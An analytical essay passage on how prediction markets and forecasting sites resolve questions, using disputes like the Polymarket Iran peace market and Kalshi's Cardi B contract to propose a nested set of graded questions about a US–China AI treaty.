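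The draft by Scher and colleagues would meet these conditions, and so would the conditional treaty if its threshold were low enough. A protocol on autonomous weapons would not, and neither would a Technology Stability Board that only evaluated finished models. The most difficult case would be a US–China cap that each government enforced at home without letting the other inspect. It would fail the last condition, on checking, even though both countries' intelligence services would be watching, and it might slow the leading developers more than any other achievable agreement. A question writer who wants that case to resolve YES should leave that condition out.

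## Who decides the outcome and on what evidence

Forecasting platforms assign the job of applying a question's criteria to the question's author, their own staff, the holders of a cryptocurrency token or a panel of named experts. These resolvers have different powers and incentives, so even with careful criteria, one site could resolve YES and another NO on the same AI treaty.

### Authors and platform staff

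On Manifold, the question's author normally decides. The site's guidelines let moderators correct a resolution if everyone agrees that it contradicts the criteria, but moderators can only comment if the author's reading is defensible, "even if poorly". The 2026 AI treaty question's author could probably defend either answer about WAICO, so traders who disagreed would have no remedy.

Authors can also profit from their own rulings. If an author gains a lot from an ambiguous resolution, the guidelines recommend only a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. When a market has a long deadline, its author may leave the site before it resolves, as could happen with Manifold's moratorium market, which runs until 2034. If the author has left and the outcome is unclear, three moderators must all agree on an answer, or they cancel the market.

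Metaculus staff decide how a question resolves, and the competition rules give them "sole discretion". Forecasters can ask for another look, and Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that was wrong on the information available at the time. But a complaint about unclear wording has to meet a higher standard of evidence if nobody raised it while the question was open, so a forecaster who notices that "binding" has two meanings should point it out before the question closes.

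The main weakness of Metaculus' approach is that it can be too literal. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* wrote that it is not uncommon for a technicality to make Metaculus resolve a question differently from how most people would answer it. The commenter also found the average Manifold market far too vague, but thought that requiring Metaculus' precision would stop many people from asking questions.

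Metaculus' staff sometimes use common sense, and forecasters can't always tell when they will. Metaculus explains that a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city by 2030 would obviously mean a new detonation, not those of 1945. But when an author asked whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature, not knowing that it already had, staff resolved the question as ambiguous. If an author who didn't know about the Council of Europe's convention asked whether there would be "a binding AI treaty", staff could follow either example.

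Kalshi's staff also decide outcomes, under a rulebook that the exchange files with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, staff apply each contract's terms to information from the source named in the contract, usually within hours. In a dispute, a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision, or the exchange can settle the contract at its last traded price. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* notes that traders have no independent body to appeal to. Kalshi writes the contracts, interprets them, and decides whether to review its own interpretation. But it has less reason to be biased than a casino, because its customers bet against each other rather than against the exchange.

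### Votes by token holders

Polymarket leaves most decisions to a system called UMA. As Polymarket describes it, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if they are wrong. If nobody objects within two hours, the market resolves. A challenger must post the same amount, and the challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that one too, the decision goes to people who own UMA's token. They debate for a day or two, then vote over about two more days.

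This procedure is quick, and the platform doesn't have to judge its own market. But a holder's votes depend on how many tokens they own, and nine anonymous holders control half the voting power, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*. Holders can also vote on markets they have bet on. Polymarket can publish clarifications of its rules for voters to consider, but these can't change the question's fundamental intent.

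### Disputes over one word

At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's half-time show. She danced and mouthed lyrics but had no microphone, so it was unclear whether she had "performed". The law firm Steptoe puts trading on who would perform at more than $47.3 million on Kalshi and $10 million on Polymarket.

Polymarket resolved its contract YES because she had been there live and in person. Kalshi defined "perform" more precisely, excluding dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but its definition didn't settle whether she had sung. Kalshi treated the outcome as ambiguous and paid the last traded price, 26 cents for each YES contract and 74 cents for each NO, instead of $1 for each winning contract. One YES trader complained to the CFTC and sought about $3,700, but the regulator distanced itself from the dispute,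 emphasising that exchanges write their own rulebooks.

A Polymarket dispute in June 2026 involved something much closer to a treaty. Traders were betting on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. To count, the agreement had to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that trading on this and related contracts had passed $345 million by 15 June.

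*Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Pakistan's prime minister announced on 14 June that the United States and Iran had declared an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations". Trump confirmed the deal the same day. The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June, and the United States published the text that day. The text repeated the word "permanent" but gave negotiators up to 60 days, or longer if both sides consented, to reach a final nuclear deal. Trump also told reporters on 17 June that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

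The token holders chose YES, and the ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the announcement. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном* (2026) reports that losing traders said they would go to court. One of these traders calculated that the seven largest holders had over half the votes, and an analysis found at least three cryptocurrency wallets that had both bet on YES and voted for it.

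The evidence that large holders changed the result is weak. While voting was still under way, The Block reported that more than 99% of the voting power had backed YES. If that share held, YES would have won easily even without the seven largest holders, although smaller ones may have copied them. YES was also a reasonable answer under the rules, which based the outcome on what the agreement indicated, not on how long the peace would last. The losing traders' better argument is that nobody had published or signed a text by the deadline. Struct shows that a companion contract on whether the two countries would *sign* an agreement by 15 June was also priced at 100% YES, although the presidents did not sign until two days later. Its rules may have counted an announcement as signing, but the title would mislead most readers.

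Traders could keep buying and selling during the dispute. Chepkova (2026) observes in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* that they were in effect betting on how the arbiters would decide. Anyone who read the price then as the chance of peace would have been badly misled.

The key words in AI treaty questions could cause similar disputes. Leaders may announce an "agreement" before anyone publishes a text, as they did with Iran. Even if a question carefully defines "binding", traders may disagree about whether the facts meet the definition, just as Kalshi's definition of "perform" still led to a dispute over whether Cardi B had sung. For example, traders could all accept that a binding promise must create obligations under international law and still disagree about whether a president's remark did so. "Limit" is more like "permanent", because a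 text can contain the word without changing what anyone does.

### Ranking the evidence

Resolvers can avoid some disputes by deciding in advance which evidence takes precedence. For a question about who has joined a treaty and whether it is in force, the order should be as follows.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Depositary's record | Who has signed or ratified, on what date, and whether the treaty is in force | Doesn't exist for many deals between two countries |
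| Treaty text | Obligations, legal form and the conditions for entry into force | Doesn't show who has joined since |
| Official statements | What a government acknowledges it has accepted | Governments describe deals in their own favour |
| News reports | Events too recent for the official record | Often confuse adoption, signature and ratification |
| Summaries and blog posts | Where to look for better evidence | May be out of date, copied or invented |

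To decide what the treaty requires, a resolver should check its text first, because a list of ratifications doesn't show whether the treaty limits development. The depositary can also have a stake in the outcome. China is probably the depositary for WAICO's founding agreement, so a resolver might want confirmation from another member before accepting a disputed ratification.

Polymarket's rules often name official information as the main source and allow "a consensus of credible reporting" as an alternative. Such a consensus works well for a signing ceremony, which dozens of reporters may watch, but badly for ratification, where the decisive act is depositing a document and many reports may repeat the same mistake. Criteria for a treaty question should therefore state that the depositary's record overrides news reports, however many there are.

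### False reports that a treaty was in force

Two web pages about the Council of Europe's AI convention show why this order matters. The first is Werner's article. According to its August 2025 update, enough countries, including the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova, had ratified the convention for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025.

The second page, *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* (dated 7 March 2026), makes much bigger claims. It says that the convention has over 30 ratifications and is binding international law, and that the US Senate approved it in a "landmark bipartisan move".

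None of this was true, because nobody ratified the convention until the EU did in May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database does not list France as a party or signatory. It also shows that the convention had only 19 signatories, including the EU, on the date of the second page, too few for 30 ratifications.

The error on Werner's page is harder to catch without a treaty database. The original article, still there below the update, correctly gives the conditions for entry into force. A fifth ratification in July 2025 would have led to entry into force on 1 November, so a resolver who checked only whether the dates made sense would have found nothing wrong.

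If a question had asked whether a binding AI treaty would enter into force by the end of 2025, a resolver who relied on Werner's page would have declared YES in November, although the correct answer was NO. The error would have hurt the best forecasters' scores most. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so zero is perfect. Someone who gave the event a 3% chance would have scored 0.94 instead of 0.0009. A resolver who relied on the March page could also have resolved a question on American ratification YES.

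An AI resolver could easily make the same mistakes. Researchers already use language models to write and resolve large numbers of forecast questions. A model searching the web in March 2026, or a person with 15 minutes for the task, might have found both pages and treated them as confirming each other, although neither cites the depositary's list of ratifications. The criteria could prevent this by requiring the resolver to open the depositary's page and answer NO unless it gives a date of entry into force that has already passed.

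Metaculus can correct such errors by resolving the question again and recalculating scores. A late correction would be much harder on Polymarket, because holders of winning tokens can redeem them for $1 each once the market resolves.

### Secret, conflicting and late evidence

Governments may keep parts of an AI agreement secret, especially the details of inspections. When Iran made its nuclear deal with six world powers in 2015, the International Atomic Energy Agency kept its separate arrangement for checking the Parchin military site confidential. An American–Chinese treaty might give each side a right to inspect data centres but leave the procedure to a classified annex. A resolver should count the right of inspection if it is in the public text, even without seeing the procedure.

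A secret annex can also undermine the public text, for instance by exempting military data centres from a cap. The non-aggression pact that Germany and the Soviet Union published in 1939 had a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe between them, which no resolver could have known about. A question writer can only state that the answer depends on public evidence and say whether a later revelation would reopen the question.

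Official accounts can conflict even after both sides have signed something. Davenport reports that in June 2026 US Vice President JD Vance said talks in Switzerland had made good progress on Iran's nuclear programme, while an Iranian spokesman said there had been "no discussion of details". As with the differing accounts of Shenzhen, a resolver should count only what both governments accept. A mediator's account can help, as Pakistan's did on 14 June, but mediators have an incentive to exaggerate their success, and the Shenzhen meeting had no mediator.

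Evidence may also emerge after the deadline. Polymarket ran a market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin before 31 May 2026. Some traders argued that Strategy had sold in time but disclosed the sale only after the deadline, in a filing with the US financial regulator. The Block reported that token holders voted NO. The text of the Iran memorandum also appeared after the contract's deadline, yet that contract resolved YES. The two results may be consistent, since leaders had announced the Iran deal in time, but a trader could not have used them to work out a general rule about late evidence.

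A question should therefore have one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. The right gap between them depends on how quickly governments publish agreements. US law requires the State Department to publish the text of an international agreement within 120 days after it enters into force, with exceptions for classified material. If the event must happen by 31 December, the question could accept evidence published by the end of April. Forecasters would wait four more months for their scores, but a deal reached in late December would have a fair chance of counting.

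### Fixed rules or expert judgement

Fixed rules are easier to predict, and they let a losing trader check whether the resolver followed them. Steptoe advises exchanges to limit their discretion because using it in a prominent market can lead to legal trouble. It also suggests testing contracts against unusual cases before trading opens.

Kalshi now uses an AI agent for such testing, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. The agent would probably detect that a question about ratification had left out "acceptance". But fixed rules can give a silly answer even when they have no gaps. PYMNTS describes a bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. The executive pronounced it "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi ruled that this didn't count.

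Rules can also fail when something happens that their writers didn't plan for. Kalshi had a $21.7 million market about Iran's leader, who died while it was open. The exchange cited an exception in that market's rules and settled it at the last price before the death, which angered traders. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the exchange added a general rule on deaths to its rulebook in early March 2026. An exchange can improve its rules for the next market, but whoever writes a question about an AI treaty by 2035 may get only one chance. By then, countries might restrain AI in a way the criteria don't cover. For example, the United States and China might each require AI chips that can't be used in large training runs without a permit, without signing an agreement.

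Expert panels can recognise an agreement like that. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The criteria name one or more people, who choose the answer that best fits the question. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may pick a replacement, so a forecaster can't be sure who will decide a question with a distant deadline. The members' opinions also matter, since a specialist in arms control might count a cap that each country monitors by satellite, while an AI safety researcher might insist on inspectors in data centres.

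A larger panel is more predictable, but only if its members don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of reading a disputed treaty as the question's author intended. If they judge independently, the majority of a panel of three will do so with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%.

For a panel of five, the figure is about 94%. But if all five had relied on Werner's update, the extra members would have made no difference, so a panel needs the same ranking of evidence as anyone else.

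For a treaty question, fixed rules should settle everything that leaves an official record, including signature, ratification, entry into force and the names of the parties. Asking a panel to decide these points would mostly add uncertainty. A panel is more useful for judging whether an unusual arrangement amounts to an agreement, or whether a text would really limit what the leading developers can build. Its members should hold no bets on the question and should publish their reasons.

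They could also reduce the uncertainty by ruling on existing cases before forecasting begins. If a panel said in advance how it would treat WAICO, the Paris Call and Bessent's account of Shenzhen, forecasters could predict much better how it would judge the next summit.

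## Asking several graded questions instead of one

Even a perfect panel can give only one answer to a YES or NO question. If 40 countries signed an AI treaty and China stayed out, a funder of treaty work would want the question to resolve YES, while a policymaker worried about Chinese developers would want it to resolve NO. Both understand the word "treaty" correctly, so better drafting can't satisfy them both.

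The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, faced the same difficulty with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts. In reply to the 2025 critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, one of LEAP's authors wrote that no single forecasting question could meet every reasonable requirement and described LEAP as a portfolio of questions.

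A natural way to ask several questions about AI treaties is to nest them, with each question adding a condition to the one before. A YES to any question then implies a YES to all the earlier ones.

### Four nested questions

The set below uses example dates. Some rules apply to all four questions:

> The questions open on 1 January 2027. The event must happen by the end of 31 December 2032 (UTC), and evidence published by 30 April 2033 counts. A treaty here means a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates obligations under international law, whatever its title. Its first signature must come after the questions open. A new protocol to an older treaty counts as a new treaty. A single treaty must meet every condition of a question.

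The questions themselves are as follows:

A forecast can ask four questions, each of which requires a yes to the one before. The first is whether at least two states or international organisations have signed a treaty whose main subject is AI, under that or any other name. The source is the depositary's list or, if there is no depositary, a text that two signatories have published. A treaty on AI weapons counts, and so does a signed exchange of letters, but a trade agreement with a chapter on AI, a UN resolution and a deal with a company do not. If a text's legal status is unclear, three named experts in international law decide by majority. The second question is whether the United States and China have both signed a treaty that meets the first, or have consented to be bound by it in another way, such as accession. The source is the depositary's list or, if there is no depositary, official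 documents in which both governments confirm it. A signature counts even if the government later disowns it, but a leader's promise to sign does not. The third question is whether a treaty that meets the second has been in force for both countries on the same day. The source is the depositary's record or, if there is no depositary, the treaty's text and confirmation from both governments, and news reports cannot override these. Provisional application by both countries counts, but a vote in either country's legislature does not count by itself. The fourth question is whether, on such a day, the treaty also banned or capped new training on the scale of the three most capable models released in the year before signing, or required permission that somebody could refuse. The source is the treaty's text, which must apply the limits to developers in both countries and keep them in place for at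 least a year. Rules that cover only weapons, or only the release or use of models, do not count. Three named AI experts with no bets on the question decide whether a cap is low enough.

A single treaty must meet all of a question's conditions because the United States and China have each signed an AI treaty that the other has not. If two treaties could meet the conditions between them, such a pair would resolve question 2 YES. The minimum is two signatories because, with a minimum of three, a treaty between the United States and China alone would fail all four questions, even if it capped training.

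The limits question doesn't require verification, so a cap that each government enforced at home would count. Someone who thinks such a cap is worthless could add a fifth question about inspections.

### Four answers to the same headline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a signing. If there is one, the forecaster gives a 40% chance that the United States and China both join a treaty. If they do, the chance that it enters into force for both is 50%, and if that happens, the chance that it limits frontier development is 30%. Since each event can happen only if the one before it does, the chances multiply:

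- Signing: 60%
- The United States and China: 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%
- In force: 0.24 × 0.5 = 12%
- Limits: 0.12 × 0.3 = 3.6%

A journalist could report any of these as "the chance of an AI treaty", and the highest is nearly 17 times the lowest. (A real forecast for the signing question might be well above 60%, since any two states are enough.)

The nested set also stays useful after a treaty is signed, when a single question about signing would have closed. If the United States and China signed a treaty tomorrow, the first two forecasts would rise to 100%, and the same forecaster would then give 50% for entry into force and 15% for limits.

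Most published forecasts give only one of these numbers. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is about whether the two governments will commit in an official document to one specific, shared way of testing AI models by the end of 2027. An automated system wrote the question and put the chance at 7%. It added that a joint account of talks, or vague language on safety, would be materially more likely, but gave no figure for that.

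Averaging forecasts made under different definitions is an error. The average of 60% and 3.6% is 31.8%, which isn't the forecaster's probability for any of the four events. Averaging usually helps when people answer the same question, because their mistakes partly cancel out, but these forecasts differ because the definitions differ. The average would also rise if a platform added another loosely worded question, even if nobody had changed their mind about diplomacy.

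Comparing forecasts that answer different questions can also mislead. An optimist who gives 12% to a US–China treaty being in force may seem to agree with a pessimist who gives 12% to any two states signing anything. To combine such forecasts, a researcher first has to convert them, by multiplying the probability of signing by estimated probabilities for the steps it leaves out. The result is only as good as those estimates, but readers can see and dispute them.

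### The main cases run through the set

The next table shows each case's status on 5 December 2026. It does not apply the rule on opening dates, which would exclude everything signed before 2027.

| Case | Signing | US and China | In force | Limits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | No | No | No | The United States has signed, but China has not |
| WAICO's founding agreement | Yes | No | No | No | China has signed, but the United States has not |
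| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No | No | No | Each government published its own list of results, and there is no treaty text |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | No | No | No | No | Only an American official has described it |
| New Delhi summit declaration | No | No | No | No | Both countries signed, but it is a political declaration |
| Paris Call | No | No | No | No | It is a political declaration that companies signed too |
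| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | States agreed only to keep drafting a text |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No | No | It is legislation, not an agreement between states |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Nobody has signed it, though it could pass all four if both countries joined |

Two treaties pass the signing question, so the set needs its rule on dates. No agreement has passed the second question. Neither of the two treaties would pass the limits question even if the missing country joined.

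### How much wording can change an answer

Experiments in other areas suggest that forecasts depend heavily on how a question describes the event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and gave random groups different versions of the same questions. The combined forecast gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the even-odds date was 2116.

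Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close together. But the one-word difference may not explain the whole 69-year gap. Grace and colleagues point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science, and that the people asked about occupations were first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Researchers who estimated a probability for each of several fixed years gave the "tasks" milestone a 50% chance of being reached within 34 years, while those who estimated a year for each of several fixed probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 17 years.

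Very small probabilities can be even less stable. *A major flaw* recounts a 2023 FRI survey on human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The LEAP author replied that the problem was measuring low probabilities, not framing in general. Either way, the limits question is the most vulnerable of the four to this instability, because its probability is the lowest. Asking for the chance of limits *if* a US–China treaty is in force would let forecasters work with a number like 30% instead.

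### Research on clusters of questions

Philip Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-term questions, each precise enough to settle, that together could inform a debate too broad for any one of them. His reason, quoted from him and J. Peter Scoblic in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), was that scenarios of the future are often too broad to be useful, while forecasts are too narrow.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried the idea on a debate about whether relations between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, and broke the debate into questions that people could forecast. It then compared the optimists with everyone else, and both groups with a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters. The two groups differed significantly on three questions,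 about public confidence in the military, big technology companies' revenue and the value of their defence contracts. The crowd sided with the less optimistic group on all three. The two groups also disagreed about whether a stronger technology sector would improve relations, which no forecast could settle. Nearly half the optimists thought it would, and none of the others did.

Asking several graded questions could help a treaty debate in the same way. Two people who put the chance of "a real AI treaty" at 20% and 2% might find that they agree about signing and disagree only about whether the Senate would consent.

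McCaslin and colleagues tested whether questions drawn from expert interviews are more informative than popular ones. Eight forecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and the 10 AI questions with the most participants on two platforms. Nine of the 13 ranked above all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times more informative about whether AI will cause human extinction.

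One of the popular questions asked about restrictions on computing power, and was the study's closest question to a treaty limit. It scored 0.13% of the maximum, against 6.34% for the highest-scoring question, which was about AI causing large-scale deaths. The exact scores mean little because there were only eight raters, most of them sceptical about AI risk. But anyone who wants treaty forecasts mainly as a guide to extinction risk should check that the forecasts would change somebody's estimate of that risk.

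The interviews also took a lot of labour, and AI can't yet replace them reliably. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models write one subquestion for each of 293 Polymarket questions, then scored each subquestion by how far the market's average price moved between the 24 hours before the subquestion was settled and the 24 hours after. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. But more capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do better.

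These studies support a nested set only indirectly. Their clusters consist of different events that bear on a larger question, while a nested set applies increasingly strict definitions to one event. Betting sites already do something similar. Polymarket often splits one event into several markets with different deadlines or thresholds, so Dai and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates from their data.

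### Indices, expert ratings and questions about conduct

A points index would give every agreement a score instead of a place in a sequence. In *Future Indices*, a CSET paper, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built one for US–China tensions. They asked a crowd to forecast four measures, subtracted the value implied by past trends from each forecast, and divided the difference by the width of the trend's margin of error. The scores were 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for fewer Chinese recipients of a US visa for exceptional ability, 0.5 for hostile public opinion and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The simple average was about 0.6. With the same forecasts, the average rose to about 0.8 when they gave trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth.

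Suppose a treaty index gave 25 points each for being legally binding, including both the United States and China, being in force for both, and limiting frontier development. An informal cap that both governments enforced at home would score 50, more than under the nested set. But a signed treaty that only obliged the two countries to hold annual talks would also score 50. A forecast of "30 points" would also be unclear, since it could mean a modest agreement is certain or a perfect one has a 30% chance.

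Experts could instead rate each agreement as a whole, which would let them recognise forms of agreement that nobody had foreseen. But a forecast of their rating is hard to interpret. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was a 23% share, which LEAP's report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why it matters what the question asks. Take someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. That person should give a 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36% chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid". The share of members who choose it is yet another quantity. FRI corrected its wording. A forecast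 that "most experts will call the treaty substantive" would mix beliefs about treaties and experts in the same way, so titotal's remedy of also asking directly about the event would help here too.

Questions about conduct cover what governments and developers do, whether or not there is an agreement. One might be whether the American or Chinese government has stopped a training run larger than any completed before. This would count restraint that came from parallel national rules without a treaty. However, a treaty that worked perfectly might leave governments nothing to stop, because developers would never start a forbidden run. Asking whether the largest training run has stopped growing avoids that problem, but developers might also stop scaling up for lack of money, and many don't publish how much computation they use.

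Conduct questions are most useful when combined with the nested set. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the largest training runs stop growing if a US–China treaty is in force, and the chance if one isn't. A small gap between the two estimates would suggest that they expect the treaty to have little effect, but a large gap wouldn't prove that the treaty caused the restraint, since a frightening accident could lead to both the treaty and the restraint. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes this weakness of conditional forecasts and suggests adding the likely common causes as further conditions as a possible remedy. The number of combinations would quickly become far larger than people could forecast, though AI systems might manage it.

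### What the set costs

Asking four questions instead of one leaves fewer forecasters for each. Even the paired Metaculus questions on a US–China treaty drew only 26 and 22 people. AI may ease this shortage, because specialised systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Alexander. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier, and experts told Alexander that the best humans were probably still ahead on those. For now, it is safer to ask an AI system for four plain probabilities than for a chain of conditional ones.

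However, plain probabilities can contradict each other. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that a treaty is in force and a 15% chance that it limits development. Both can't be right if the second event requires the first. A market trader could exploit this by buying YES on the in-force question for 10 cents and NO on the limits question for 85 cents. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least a dollar whatever happens. But few traders would tie up money until 2033 for a gain of 5%, so the contradiction could last for years. Researchers can still detect it long before the questions resolve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies such checks to AI forecasters, and its test set includes 1,000 invented questions that resolve by or in 2028.

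Asking for each step's conditional probability and multiplying the answers prevents contradictions but compounds mistakes. If every probability in the earlier example were 10 percentage points too high, the estimated chance of limits would be 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 8.4%, more than double the correct 3.6%.

Four sets of criteria also contain more wording to dispute. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on whether American forces would enter Iran. The market's price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that an operation to rescue an F-15E's crew didn't count, but it then resolved YES. The 3.6% on the limits question would likewise partly reflect guesses about what the experts will consider a low enough cap.

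Agreements don't have to develop in the order of the questions, and careful drafting can't fix this. A treaty in which the United States and Europe capped training and denied chips to outsiders would pass only the signing question, as would a promise by two small states to exchange students. Putting the limits question second would separate those two cases without changing the 3.6% chance of meeting all four conditions, but an unambitious treaty between the United States and China would then pass only the first question. A binding Security Council resolution, or a non-binding cap that both countries wrote into national law, would pass none of the questions in either order. A question writer who wants to catch these should add a separate question, with no treaty requirement, on whether the leading developers in both countries face an enforceable limit.
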